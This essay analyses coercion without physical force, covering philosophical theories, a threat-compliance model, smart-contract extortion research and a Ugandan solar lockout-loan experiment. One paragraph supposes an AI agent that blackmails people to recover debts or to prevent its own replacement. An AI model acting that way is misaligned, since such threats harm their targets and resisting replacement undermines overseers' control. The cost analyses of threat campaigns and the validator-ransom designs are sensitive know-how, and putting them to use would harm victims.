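# Technology-Enabled Coercion Without Physical Force: How It Works and How Feasible It Is

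## What counts as coercion when nobody is touched?

Technology-enabled coercion without physical force is the use of automated or programmed systems to make people do what they would otherwise refuse to do, without anyone touching them. For example, a lender might fit a car bought on credit with a device that can disable the ignition remotely. The day after missing a payment, the borrower receives a phone message that the engine will not start unless they pay by Friday. The borrower needs the car to get to work, so they pay. No bailiff visited, and perhaps nobody at the lender's office knew that the message had been sent.

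Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make refusal worse for them than they are entitled to expect. The operator, which may be a person, a company, a state or an AI system, makes the demand, and the target receives it. The operator needs a lever, something it can take away, expose or damage, such as a car, an account or a reputation. The main difficulty is deciding what the target is entitled to expect. For example, if a lender threatens to disable a borrower's car, two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether this is coercion, because one thinks the loan contract gave the lender the right to stop the engine and the other thinks no contract should give that right.

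### Threats, offers and the baseline

Philosophers gave the concept little close attention until 1969, when Robert Nozick published an essay called "Coercion" that set the terms for nearly everyone after him. Scott Anderson, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, condenses Nozick's account into six clauses. They fit the borrower like this:

1. The lender wants to keep the borrower from doing something, in this case holding on to the money.
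2. The lender communicates a claim to the borrower.
3. According to the claim, if the borrower holds on to the money, the lender will bring about a consequence that makes doing so less attractive than paying.
4. The borrower finds the claim credible.
5. The borrower does not hold on to the money.
6. Part of the borrower's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

All six clauses must hold. Nozick deliberately left force out of them because coercion, on his account, works through the target's choice. When police carry a protester out of a building, the protester has not chosen anything. A demand made by software therefore fits the account. So does a bluff, since the fourth clause requires only that the target believe the claim.

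Under the fifth clause, the lender has only attempted coercion if the borrower takes the bus instead of paying. Suppose a program sends an identical demand to 10,000 people and 200 of them pay. By Nozick's list, the operator has coerced 200 people and only attempted to coerce the other 9,800, though the operator did the same thing to everyone. Anderson objects that the difference between success and failure may depend on the target's mood that day. Some writers avoid this problem by reserving "coercion" for the completed act and calling the attempt "coercive", which seems sensible when one operator targets many people.

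The third clause poses a larger problem. Threats and offers have the same logical form, in which the operator will do something if the target does one thing and not if the target does another. A robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". To tell a threat from an offer, one compares the outcome the target likes less with the baseline, the situation used to judge whether the proposal leaves the target worse off. The robber's victim would normally keep her wallet and come to no harm, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who declines to pay a travel agent gets no holiday, but nobody normally gets a free holiday, so the travel agent is making an offer.

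Nozick's phrase "normal or natural or expected course of events" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. He illustrated the problem with a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what anyone owes another human being. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preference to decide in every case, but then an electricity company coerces every customer it warns about an unpaid bill, because the customer would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book remains the standard treatment, always used a moral baseline and added a second test. The operator must propose to make the target worse off than the target ought to be,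 often by violating a right, and the target must have no reasonable choice except to give in. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it would be much harder to say the same of committing a murder.

Joel Feinberg's case of the lecherous millionaire challenges all of this. A mother cannot pay for the surgery that would save her gravely ill child, and a millionaire offers to pay if she becomes his mistress. Feinberg judged the offer coercive. To her it amounts to "sleep with me or your child dies", which is hard to distinguish from a threat to shoot the child. Yet she keeps every option she had before and gains one more. Ian Hunt has answered that she can take the new option only by closing another, so she gains freedom as a parent and loses it in her sexual life. Kristján Kristjánsson thinks the proposal is not a pure offer, since the words "only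 if" put an obstacle in her way.

Under Wertheimer's test, the millionaire coerces her only if she has a claim to his money. Otherwise he exploits her vilely but does not coerce her, and the definition given above yields the same result. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance after making sure that nobody on the island can build a boat. He argues that the offer should be judged against the position the islander would be in without the employer's interference, and that by this standard it is coercive. By the same reasoning, the millionaire would be coercing her if he had quietly scared off the other donors.

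Zimmerman's point matters for machines because an operator can disable one before making any demand. Suppose a lender stops a borrower's car and then writes that it will start again on payment. This looks like an offer to someone with a disabled car, but it is a threat because the borrower had a right to drive the car. Disabling it before sending the message does not change that. The contract still matters, however. A lender who follows the agreed terms, gives notice and asks only for the sum due is in a similar position to the electricity company. The same device and message become coercive if the lender demands money the borrower does not owe or skips a hearing to which the borrower has a right.

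### Coercion as the power to enforce

Most writers on coercion, including Nozick, Feinberg and Wertheimer, take what Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls the pressure approach. They study how a threat changes what the target expects to gain or lose. He thinks this is the wrong place to start. Such theories, which he had already described in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* as focused on the person coerced, hardly ask how the coercer came to be in a position to threaten anyone. On his own enforcement approach, a powerful agent coerces by building up or drawing on a large difference in power and using it, through threats or handcuffs for example, to narrow what another person can do. On this view, a law against murder coerces even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway.

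Anderson is concerned with the power to disable people broadly, and his central cases are killing, shackling and locking up. He treats denying someone food, shelter or tools as a less central case, and notes that it usually depends on physical enforcement of property rights. A person forbidden food by decree can simply take some unless somebody is ready to stop them. In a 2010 footnote he names a newer variety, the power to shut people out of banking, credit and payment services, which grows when a few institutions hold it and act together. That description fits the means of coercion in a digital economy fairly well.

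Bluffs seem to be a problem for Anderson's account, because a bluffer has no power to enforce anything. He answers that the bluffer free-rides on people who do. A text message from a fake tax inspector frightens people because real tax inspectors exist and do collect. If too many people bluff without ever carrying out a threat, the fear they all rely on fades. Conversely, if an operator's power is unfamiliar, the target may not believe in it, even when they ought to be frightened.

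An investigator following Nozick would read the message the software sent and ask what the target believed when it arrived, while one following Anderson would ask who can operate the switch, what else that switch controls, and what would happen to a target who tried to turn things back on. Anderson's questions are more useful when a company or state has power over millions of accounts, because it has that power before it sends anyone a message.

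Anderson's account has trouble with blackmail. A stranger with a stolen photograph cannot lock anyone up or starve them, yet people pay. The account can cover cases where exposure would cost victims their safety or their ability to function in society, as exposure of someone's homosexuality or ancestry has done, because the blackmailer then relies on the power of a hostile majority. Anderson treats blackmail over a hidden misdeed separately, arguing that the victim created the weakness. That distinction may help in assigning blame, but it does little to explain why the demand works, which the pressure approach explains better.

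### Two meanings of "without physical force"

Anderson defines force as physical means used to move, manipulate, invade or constrain a human body. Stopping an engine by radio signal is not force in that sense. But "without physical force" can mean two different things.

"Nobody is touched" can mean that nobody uses force when the operator makes the demand. A court summons sent by email and a gangster's text message both fit this meaning, but they are coercion backed by force, because the police can enforce the first and a gunman the second. The phrase can also mean that no force backs the demand at all, so a target who keeps refusing will never meet a police officer, a bailiff or a thug. Far fewer cases fit this second meaning.

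A practical way to sort these cases is to ask what happens if the target refuses. The borrower could pay a mechanic to tear out the device, but the prospect of a lawsuit and a repossession agent, both backed by the police, is a deterrent. The message on the borrower's phone is therefore ultimately backed by force. If the blackmail victim refuses, the photograph goes to family and colleagues, and their reactions cause the harm. The force of the law is on the victim's side, which makes blackmail over images one of the clearest examples of a demand with no force behind it.

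Thomas Aquinas, Thomas Hobbes and the twentieth-century jurist Hans Kelsen all tied coercion to the force that rulers and states can use, so they would have doubted that pressure without physical force counts. John Stuart Mill was the exception among classic writers. He thought that social stigma did more than legal penalties to silence unpopular opinions, and that shutting people out of earning a living was as effective as prison. A company that can close someone's only source of income with a line of code has the power that worried Mill. Whether it could keep that power without courts and police to protect it is a separate question.

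### Who decides: a person, a rule or a machine

Different parts of coercion can be automated. In the simplest case, a blackmailer picks the victim, writes the demand, and uses software to send it or to search a stolen mailbox for damaging material. The software saves labour, but the blackmailer still makes every decision and can have second thoughts.

A lender can decide once, as a fixed rule, that any account three days overdue will trigger a warning and any account seven days overdue will trigger a lockout, which disables the device until the user pays. Nobody then makes a decision about an individual borrower. The intention that Nozick's first clause requires belongs to whoever wrote the rule, much as it belongs to a legislature that uses a statute to threaten everyone at once. But there is no longer a person who might listen to an excuse, so a borrower whose payment went astray at the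 bank gets the same treatment as one who never meant to pay, unless the designers foresaw the difference.

The furthest degree is an AI agent that itself chooses what to demand and from whom. Such an agent is an AI model that can take actions through tools, such as sending messages or making payments. A person may have given it a goal, say to recover a debt or to prevent its own replacement, without thinking of threats as a means. Both philosophical approaches are hard to apply here. Anderson notes that each treats coercion as an agent's intentional act, and people disagree about whether a language model intends anything. The target's position is the same either way. If the system can read the target's mail, has composed a believable threat and can carry it out, it meets Nozick's conditions on communication, consequence and credibility just as a human blackmailer would, along with Anderson's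 requirement of real power over the target. It is unclear who is responsible, because there may be no one who wanted this particular threat.

### Can coercion without contact amount to torture?

Some human rights lawyers and clinicians think the harm can go far beyond the lost car or ruined evening in the earlier examples. Article 1 of the Convention against Torture covers severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", that someone inflicts intentionally and for a purpose such as obtaining a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing. *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020), a report to the UN Human Rights Council by Nils Melzer, then the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, defines psychological torture as the purposeful infliction of severe mental suffering without the use of severe physical pain.

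He also treated the victim's powerlessness as essential, which normally means custody. But he argued that it can arise in other ways, for example through serious and immediate threats, through domestic violence in which one partner controls the other's life, or, depending on the circumstances, through cyberbullying and state-sponsored persecution. He used this reasoning to outline what he called "cybertorture", in which states, companies and organised criminals can watch, threaten and shame a person from a distance. They have far more power than the target and almost no risk of punishment, and the target often has no means of defence or escape. He suggested that the attacker's anonymity may make the helplessness worse, as a blindfold does during interrogation.

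Melzer explored this idea "in a preliminary manner". He cited studies that linked cyberbullying to high levels of anxiety and depression and a raised risk of suicide, and reasoned that a systematic government campaign could well cause suffering severe enough for a finding of torture. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the studies did not examine government campaigns.

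Pau Pérez-Sales, editor-in-chief of the journal *Torture*, has since developed a much broader account on a similar basis. *Coercion without contact* (Pérez-Sales, 2026) argues that technology can cause severe suffering without physical contact by keeping people exposed, uncertain, isolated or publicly disgraced. It groups the practices into three domains. Mental-directed interventions read or alter mental states, for example when an interrogator records a detainee's brainwaves to look for the response that occurs when a person recognises something, even while denying it. Social control makes people identifiable and governable through spyware, face recognition, risk scores, internet shutdowns and account suspensions. Social influence affects what people believe, fear and dare to do through disinformation, covert persuasion, harassment, the publication of private data and fabricated images.

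These domains include much more than threats. A disinformation campaign may frighten nobody and demand nothing, in which case it is not coercion in Nozick's or Wertheimer's sense. Pérez-Sales uses coercion to classify practices and says that it does not replace the legal elements of torture. His list is therefore best read as a list of harms, some of which include a demand and a penalty. Using spyware to collect compromising material for blackmail fits both his list and the narrower sense of coercion.

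Critics can fairly say that this stretches the legal concept. The Convention covers what officials do or tolerate, but much of this conduct comes from companies, partners and anonymous criminals. The ban on torture is also absolute, and it may lose some of its force if it comes to cover every distressing experience with technology. Some states have resisted even a modest extension. When the United States ratified the Convention, it declared that mental suffering meant "prolonged mental harm" from a limited set of causes. Sjors Ligthart and others offer a simpler alternative. They hold that the existing rights to privacy, to freedom of thought and against self-incrimination already cover most of the new techniques, provided that courts interpret them with care.

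One reply is that the Convention explicitly names mental suffering, and the Committee against Torture, which monitors it, has rejected the American reading as too narrow. Melzer also held that the term should not cover mere inconvenience or discomfort. Pérez-Sales answers the point about officials by arguing that state and private surveillance now share databases and suppliers, so a strict division between them misses how repression works. He does not claim that everything on his map is torture. He writes that electronic tagging of offenders is not torture in itself, though it may contribute to degrading treatment where it causes chronic stress and isolation. He sets no fixed threshold. He asks courts to weigh severity and intention first, then circumstances such as the imbalance of power, the secrecy of the method and the chance of redress, and to consider the accumulated effect rather than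 each act alone.

That reply is convincing for a government that spies on a dissident, freezes her accounts and threatens her family for two years. It is much weaker for a lone extortionist with no official behind him, whose conduct fits the ordinary law of extortion better. The missing threshold is also a problem, because an official who wants to stay within the law cannot tell in advance which acts would count as coercion.

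The evidence is thin too, as Pérez-Sales admits. Most of the literature is legal and normative, and there is little clinical work on these harms. Individual testimony alone cannot settle much, because a single account may not be enough to distinguish a documented campaign of surveillance from an online quarrel or a delusion of persecution. He wants studies that compare groups and that spend several years following people whose surveillance has been independently proven.

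## Why do people give in to a threat, and what changes when a machine makes it?

Someone who receives a threat has to guess what will happen if they refuse and what will happen if they comply. The borrower from the earlier example must guess whether the lender will really stop the car if the payment stays overdue, and whether the car will keep running if the lender gets the money. A threat can fail on either guess, though the second is easy to overlook. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the two guesses combine with the sums at stake.

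### What the target weighs

Let c be the cost of complying and h the harm threatened, both in money. Let p be the chance, as the target sees it, that the harm follows a refusal, and q the chance that it comes even after complying. A target who refuses expects to lose p × h. A target who complies loses c for certain and still expects to lose q × h. Complying is the cheaper choice when c + q × h is less than p × h, which is the same as

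c < (p − q) × h

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish something that would do the target $10,000 of harm. She thinks there is a 30% chance that he will publish if she refuses and a 10% chance that he will publish even if she pays. She will therefore give in to any demand below (0.3 − 0.1) × $10,000, or $2,000. Then a friend tells her that blackmailers often come back for more, and she raises her estimate of the chance that he will publish after being paid to 25%. Her limit falls to $500, although she still thinks there is a 30% chance that he will publish if she refuses.

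If she thinks he will publish whether or not she pays, p equals q and she has no reason to pay anything. Both numbers are her own estimates, so a bluff can also work. Complying can burden her beyond the sum demanded, because she may have to borrow the money or buy a cryptocurrency she has never used, and paying may mark her as someone who pays.

The formula assumes a calm target who sees no difference between a certain loss of $2,000 and a one-in-five chance of losing $10,000. Many people would pay extra for certainty, some would refuse on principle and take the loss, and others pay in a panic because the message gives them an hour. Adjusting c and h can account for all of these reactions, but then almost any behaviour fits some choice of numbers and the formula predicts nothing. It is more useful for showing which changes make a threat stronger or weaker than for predicting what one person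 will do.

### What the operator weighs

The operator spends k on each target, demands d and, with no other costs, breaks even when the share of targets who pay equals k/d. If it takes $50 of work to find and threaten each person and the demand is $500, 10% must pay. If software cuts the cost to $1, the share falls to 0.2%. With 10,000 targets, the operator then needs 20 people to pay instead of 1,000.

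Carrying out threats may cost money too. If the operator spends e on punishing each person who refuses, the share who must pay for the operator to break even becomes (k + e)/(d + e). If each punishment takes $100 of work, about 17% must pay even when messages cost $1 each. Cheap messages therefore help an operator much less if a person still has to carry out the punishment, unless the operator is bluffing and never punishes anyone.

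The operator also risks getting caught. If each target brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of an arrest or lawsuit that would cost the operator $20,000, the expected cost per target rises by $20. The share of targets who must pay for the operator to break even then rises from 0.2% to 4.2%. The section on blackmail discusses whether real campaigns reach such shares.

### The six conditions

These terms yield six conditions that make a threat without force likely to work and worth making:

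1. Observation. The operator must be able to tell whether the target complied. An operator who cannot tell will punish the obedient and the disobedient alike, so p equals q. A lender sees a missing payment at once, but a husband who forbids his wife to see a friend has to watch her.
2. Lever. The harm that the operator can do must matter to the target. This sets h.
3. Credibility. The target must believe that the penalty will follow a refusal, which means a high p.
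4. Assurance. The target must believe that complying will end the threat, which means a low q.
5. Protection of the operator. The target, the police or the courts must not be able to make the demand cost more than it brings in.
6. Low cost per target. The operator must be able to find, threaten and, if necessary, punish each person cheaply enough for the expected payments to cover it.

An operator who wants obedience more than profit can keep up a threat for a while without a financial return. A government may spend far more on silencing a dissident than it could ever recover, and a jealous partner may not care how much time it takes.

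The conditions can also conflict. When anyone can send 10,000 threats for a few dollars, receiving one is poor evidence that the sender can do any harm. If the target thinks that only one such sender in fifty holds anything, p cannot exceed 0.02. With h at $10,000, the target will then pay at most $200, even with perfect assurance. Automation lowers the operator's cost, but it also lowers the most that a sceptical target will pay unless the operator can show that the lever is real.

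### Carrying out a threat that has already failed

Even an operator who is able to carry out a threat can have trouble making it credible. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the person making a threat often has no reason to carry it out, either before or after the other side refuses. Once a blackmailer's victim has refused to pay, publishing the photograph earns him nothing, takes some effort and gives the police a fresh lead. If he cares only about money, he will drop the matter. A victim who works this out in advance sets p, the probability that he will publish, at zero and does not pay. "The threat and not its fulfillment gains the end," Schelling wrote, so the blackmailer has to find a way to commit himself to publishing beforehand.

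Schelling listed several ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can bluff, or pretend to be so vengeful that he would act even if it hurt him too. He can stake his reputation, so that backing down would weaken his later threats. He can sign a contract with a third party that obliges him to act, or hand the matter to an agent who is paid to carry out threats and suffers none of the other consequences. Best of all, he can arrange things so that the other side has the last chance to avoid the harm. Schelling's example is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so that another driver who sees this has to give way.

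In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Schelling added that it is hard to stop an opponent from expecting what his children called "one more chance". He described a 1959 meeting where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, and his colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically". Schelling allowed that such displays can impress people, but he thought a serious government ought to have something better than a performance.

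Software can carry out a threat automatically. Under the lender's seven-day lockout rule, the lockout happens unless a member of staff steps in to prevent it. Schelling's difficulty was that punishing someone leaves the threatener slightly worse off and gains nothing. When punishing takes no effort and mercy takes ten minutes of someone's time, a lazy or indifferent operator will carry out the threat.

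But a lender can still call off a scheduled lockout, and a borrower who knows that will phone and ask for one more chance. A machine that even its owner cannot stop commits the owner far more firmly, but commercial systems rarely work like that. When an agent tells a borrower that "the system" has decided and nothing can be done, this may be true, or it may be the kind of bluff Schelling described, in which the operator claims to have given up a choice it still has.

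The target must also know about the commitment beforehand. A car that stops without warning punishes the borrower, but it cannot have influenced whether the borrower paid on time. Automatic enforcement also helps some operators more than others. A lender with 10,000 borrowers can already make its next threat more believable by punishing one of them, if the others hear about it. An anonymous extortionist who uses a new name for every message cannot build that reputation, so he would gain more from an automatic penalty that his victim could verify.

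Making a threat bigger does not easily make up for making it less believable. Schelling thought a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. In the model, if the harm rises from $10,000 to $100,000 but the gap between p and q shrinks from 0.2 to 0.01, the limit falls from $2,000 to $1,000.

Schelling also described defences against threats. Most work by committing the target first, and all must be in place before the threat is made. A bank fits its vault with a time lock so that the clerk cannot open it for a robber. Trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. At Yale, instructors had no power to change a grade once it was on record, so a student gained nothing by threatening them. Someone who spreads the possible loss through insurance, or who cannot receive messages, is also a poor target.

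Automation makes these defences less effective as deterrents. They are meant to persuade the threatener that a threat would be pointless, which works only if the threatener checks for them. An operator who spends $1 per target does not check who has a time lock. The lock still stops the clerk from handing over the money, but it no longer prevents the demand, and if the penalty is automatic, the clerk suffers it despite being unable to comply.

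### Excuses, errors and the promise to stop

Schelling warned that if a threatener commits himself and the other side is genuinely ignorant or stubborn, both lose. Both also lose when the target cannot comply. A lockout cannot make a borrower pay if she has lost her job and has no money, and without the car she may take longer to find work. A person handling the case might see this and wait a month, but the seven-day rule would stop the car on schedule.

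A fixed rule will also punish some people who complied, like the borrower whose payment went astray at the bank. Such errors weaken the threat because they raise q. Suppose a rigid system punishes 95% of those who refuse (p = 0.95) and, by mistake, 15% of those who pay (q = 0.15). If its targets know this, the gap between p and q is 0.80. Now suppose the operator employs a reviewer, who forgives a few people who should have paid but corrects most mistakes, so that p falls to 0.85 and q to 0.02. The gap is now 0.83. Reviewing complaints can therefore make the threat slightly stronger, although the reviewer's salary adds to the cost per target.

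A low q also requires a promise to stop. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same 1966 book, Schelling wrote that pain must appear "contingent on his behavior", meaning the victim's, so a threat needs a matching assurance that the victim will be spared after giving in. Automation helps much more with the threat than with the assurance. Carrying out a threat takes one action at a set time, such as publishing a file on Friday, but keeping the promise requires the operator never to use the lever, which cannot be scheduled. A blackmailer who takes the money still has the photograph, and deleting one copy does not show that there was only one. The lender can give a better assurance because the loan ends, and a mechanic can remove the device once the borrower has paid the last instalment.

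### What the target could do instead

The compliance model treats the harm of refusing as fixed, but operators can spend money to increase it. How much they spend depends partly on what else the target could do. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models this for slavery, serfdom and modern forced labour. An employer buys a quantity g of "guns", which include armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers. A worker who refuses the job gets her outside option (what she could have elsewhere) minus g. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work. The employer, who sees only whether the work succeeds, pays her for success and can punish her for failure.

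Each unit of guns (g) makes refusing one unit worse for the worker, so the employer can cut the wage for success by one unit without losing the worker. The employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability a, and a rises with the worker's effort. One more unit of guns therefore saves the employer a on average, and the employer keeps buying guns until the next unit costs more than that. An employer who wants more effort will pay the success wage more often, so cutting it saves more, and the employer coerces more.

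In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers threaten workers with good alternatives less heavily, even though it might seem that heavier threats would be needed to keep them. Good alternatives make a worker expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort, pays the success wage less often, and gains less from coercion. When coercion is cheaper, employers use more of it and get more effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write that its cost depends mainly on institutions, regulations and technology. If, for example, the cost rises with the square of the amount of coercion, halving the cost doubles the amount used even at the same level of effort, and effort then rises too. Cheaper coercion always leaves the worker worse off. It also leaves society as a whole worse off, because the employer uses up real resources merely to shift value from the worker to himself.

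A worker's outside option also depends on other employers, because if she escapes she may end up with another employer just as coercive. If the chance of that is one in two, each unit of coercion in general use lowers her outside option by one unit. If the chance is four in five, each unit lowers it by four. By analogy, a borrower gains little from changing lenders if every lender in town fits the same device.

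The analogy has limits. Acemoglu and Wolitzky had physical force and the threat of it in mind, although their model requires only that refusing leaves the worker worse off. They assume that the employer has already found the worker and does not compete for her, that she has no savings, that neither side minds risk, and that punishing her for failure costs nothing. They largely avoid Schelling's problem, because the employer pays for the guns in advance and a worker who refuses suffers the harm automatically. They also leave out the politics that decide whether the state helps employers coerce people.

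The most important assumption is that the employer cannot observe effort directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if the employer could dictate effort, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on the worker's outside options. Their result may therefore apply to a delivery platform that wants its couriers to work harder, but it gives much less reason to expect that a blackmailer who wants a single payment will threaten well-connected victims less. For those victims we have to rely on the simpler model, in which an alternative helps by reducing h. For example, a borrower who lives next to a bus stop loses less when the lender disables the car.

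### Putting the bargain into code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when set conditions are met. Because a network of computers runs it, its author cannot stop it unless the program allows it. This makes it closer than a lender's software to a machine its owner cannot call off.

*The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) examines how criminals might use smart contracts. In its cases, one person offers a reward for a crime, such as stealing a secret, and a stranger commits it and collects. The two have good reason not to trust each other, since either may cheat and the police have infiltrated the reputation systems that online criminals rely on. A smart contract can hold the reward and release it when someone submits proof, and in some cases the person offering it can "set up a contract and walk away". Juels and colleagues call a contract commission-fair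 if it guarantees that either the crime takes place and the criminal gets paid, or neither happens.

This was hard to achieve. In a simple design for buying a stolen digital key, the key's owner could cancel the key, making it worthless, and then claim the reward. Juels and colleagues found ways around such flaws and reported that a contract for leaking secrets would already run efficiently on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs. For crimes in the physical world, a contract would need a trustworthy data feed to report what had happened. The paper gives no security proof for these crimes because that would require modelling the physical world. Its other proofs assume that the blockchain is always available and correct.

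For a threat to work, the victim must also be able to trust a stranger's promise to stop if they comply. Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, studied whether code could make that promise reliable. Validators are the computers that check Ethereum's transactions. Each validator's owner deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the network destroys part of the deposit if the validator appears to cheat, a penalty called slashing. A validator has one key for its daily work and another for withdrawing the deposit. A thief with only the first key cannot withdraw the deposit, but can cheat in the owner's name and get it slashed.

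In the modeled bargain, the owner pays a ransom into a smart contract. The thief receives it only if the validator leaves the network without being slashed; otherwise the owner gets it back. Leaving is public, so the contract can check it, and irreversible, so the thief's key is useless against that deposit afterwards. The owner does best to pay any ransom below the total penalty minus the cost of raising the money. This is the compliance formula with p = 1 and q = 0, because the owner is certain to be harmed after refusing and certain to be safe after paying.

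The assurance is strong, but the threat is less credible. If slashing the validator costs the thief anything, a thief who meets a refusal does better to walk away, as in Schelling's argument. Bhudia and colleagues reply that the network rewards whoever reports a cheating validator, which may cover the cost, but they say they know of no way for the thief to be sure of reporting first. They add that the thief can prove possession of the key, but this shows only that the thief can carry out the threat, not that the thief will. Their sketch of the contract triggers the penalty automatically at the deadline, which would solve the problem, but in the game they analyse the thief still chooses whether to carry out the threat.

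Bhudia and colleagues also considered a thief who promises not to harm the validator while it keeps working. A contract can enforce that promise only for a set period, after which the thief can demand more, and the thief can never prove that the key is gone. A clear-headed owner would therefore pay much less each time. An inexperienced one might pay nearly the full amount at once, hoping the problem would go away. The researchers advise owners who are considering payment to insist on a deal in which the validator leaves.

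Each victim's loss depends partly on how many others are slashed. Under the rules Bhudia and colleagues describe, one part of the penalty takes a fraction of the validator's deposit equal to three times the fraction of all deposits that the network has recently slashed. This part is close to nothing for a lone validator, half the deposit if the network slashes a sixth of all deposits, and the whole deposit if it slashes a third. An attacker who held enough keys at once could therefore threaten each owner with a much larger loss. Bhudia and colleagues assume the key has already been stolen, though, and present a proof of concept rather than a record of actual extortion. They leave the police out of the model and acknowledge that victims could bargain the ransom down.

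Code can enforce bribes in a similar way, though a bribe is an offer and not a threat, since a validator who declines is no worse off. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built contracts that pay Ethereum validators for acting against the network's interests. They calculated that a briber could replace a recent part of the ledger by offering less than 0.09 ether, then about $334, to validators who care only about profit. The low price depends on there being enough such validators. By the paper's formula, a briber who holds a tenth of all deposits would need them to hold nearly half of the rest.

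Another of their contracts pays validators to leave the network, but a validator can take the bribe, leave, and return under a new address. The contract can verify the departure but not that the validator will stay away. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest replacing the single bribe with regular payments for as long as the validator's money stays out of the network, though they have not built this version. The blackmailer's victim has the same problem with the photograph, and no public ledger would show any copies the blackmailer kept.

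Juels and colleagues discussed tracing criminal money or refusing to accept it, but noted that cryptocurrency users had disliked such ideas. They proposed instead that a set of authorities or participants should have the power to remove a criminal contract from the blockchain, though they admitted that nobody knew who the authorities should be or whether users would accept them. This power could weaken a threat before anyone used it, because a target who knows that somebody can halt the program has a reason to refuse and ask for help.

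## What happens when a company can switch off something a person needs?

A company that remotely locks a lamp it has sold can promise to unlock it after payment, and the customer can check within minutes whether the lamp works. Most threats without force don't come with a promise the target can check this way. A blackmailer, for example, cannot prove that he has deleted a photograph.

### How a lockout works

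In *Digital Collateral* (2024), the economists Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram studied lockout with Fenix International, then the largest seller of home solar systems in Uganda. Most of the detail below comes from their 2021 working paper of the article, as revised in July 2023.

Fenix's most popular system ran LED lamps and a radio and charged phones. The customer agreed to a contract, paid $5 to $10 down and took the system home. After that she sent small mobile money payments from her phone. If a payment was late, the system locked and the battery stopped releasing electricity until she paid again. She kept the equipment the whole time, and nobody had to go to her house to cut off the power.

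Lenders use the same arrangement for other goods. PayJoy, a San Francisco company, has sold smartphones on credit with a remote lock since 2016, mostly in Mexico, and two of India's largest consumer lenders do something similar. The Mexican telephone company Telmex lends customers money for computers and can cut off their internet connection if they don't repay. Ford has applied for a patent on a system that could turn off the air conditioning, stereo or cruise control of a borrower who falls behind.

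Ordinary collateral does two things for a lender. A lender who takes back a car can sell it, and a borrower who might lose the car has a reason to pay. Lockout gives the borrower the reason to pay but gives the lender nothing to sell. In the model that Gertler and colleagues built, a household with enough money pays when

r ≤ s × v

Here r is the payment, v is what the device is worth to the household over the period, and s is the share of that value the lock removes. This is the compliance formula from the previous section, with s in place of the gap between p and q. Suppose the payment is $0.80 and a day of light is worth $1. If the lock removes all the light, paying is worthwhile. If the household can get half the benefit from a kerosene lamp, the lock removes only $0.50 of value, and they will not pay.

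A stronger lock also takes more away from households that can't pay that day, without benefiting the lender. Gertler and colleagues found that, for this reason, a moderately strong lock, such as one that allows a few missed payments, can leave borrowers and lenders together better off than a perfect lock.

### The test with school-fee loans

In May 2019 the researchers texted 27,081 Fenix customers who had paid off their solar systems and asked whether they wanted a loan for school fees. About 3,300 said yes. The loan was 300,000 Ugandan shillings (about $81), or roughly 6% of an average household's yearly income. A borrower paid a deposit of $13, received seven free days of light, and then owed 3,000 shillings (about $0.80) a day for 100 days. Someone who paid every day faced an annual interest rate of 119%. The median borrower paid more slowly, which lowered the rate to 92%, because Fenix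 at first charged no extra for late payment, though it did shut off the light.

The researchers randomly assigned the interested customers to a control group of 619, which received no offer, or to one of three groups that a call centre phoned with an offer.

| Group | What the customer agreed to | Did a missed payment lock the system? | Customers reached | Took the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | A loan with lockout | Yes | 498 | 217 (44%) |
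| Surprise unsecured | A loan with lockout | No, because staff dropped the condition after the customer accepted | 821 | 376 (46%) |
| Unsecured | A loan without lockout | No | 855 | 438 (51%) |

A lock can raise repayment both by pushing borrowers to pay and by deterring people who expect to miss payments from taking the loan. The surprise group makes it possible to separate these effects. Its customers accepted the same terms as the secured group, so any difference in repayment between those two groups must come from the lock itself. But they repaid without a lock, as the unsecured group did, so any difference from that group must come from who accepted the loan.

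Gertler and colleagues found that 66% of secured borrowers had paid off the loan after 200 days, compared with 47% of unsecured borrowers, which they report as a 19-point fall in default. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the pressure of the lock and one-third to selection, although the selection effect alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Pressure accounted for nearly all of the improvement among customers with a poor record on their original solar loan, while selection accounted for most of it among those with a good record.

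Lockout raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points in the journal article and by 38 in the 2023 draft. The secured loans in the experiment still lost 3.7% a month, according to the draft, while the unsecured loans lost 6.9%. Fenix normally lent this much only to customers who had already repaid smaller loans, but the researchers had loosened that rule to get a bigger sample. Secured loans that Fenix had made under its usual rules in 2018 earned 5.1% a month, so even with lockout the lender had to choose its borrowers to make a profit.

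In a household with three school-aged children, the offer of a loan raised the chance that each child was enrolled from 88% to 91%, cut absences by 0.7 days per child a month and raised school spending per child by about a quarter. The effects were similar with and without the lock, so they came from the money. The argument for also crediting the lock is that no lender would keep making unsecured loans.

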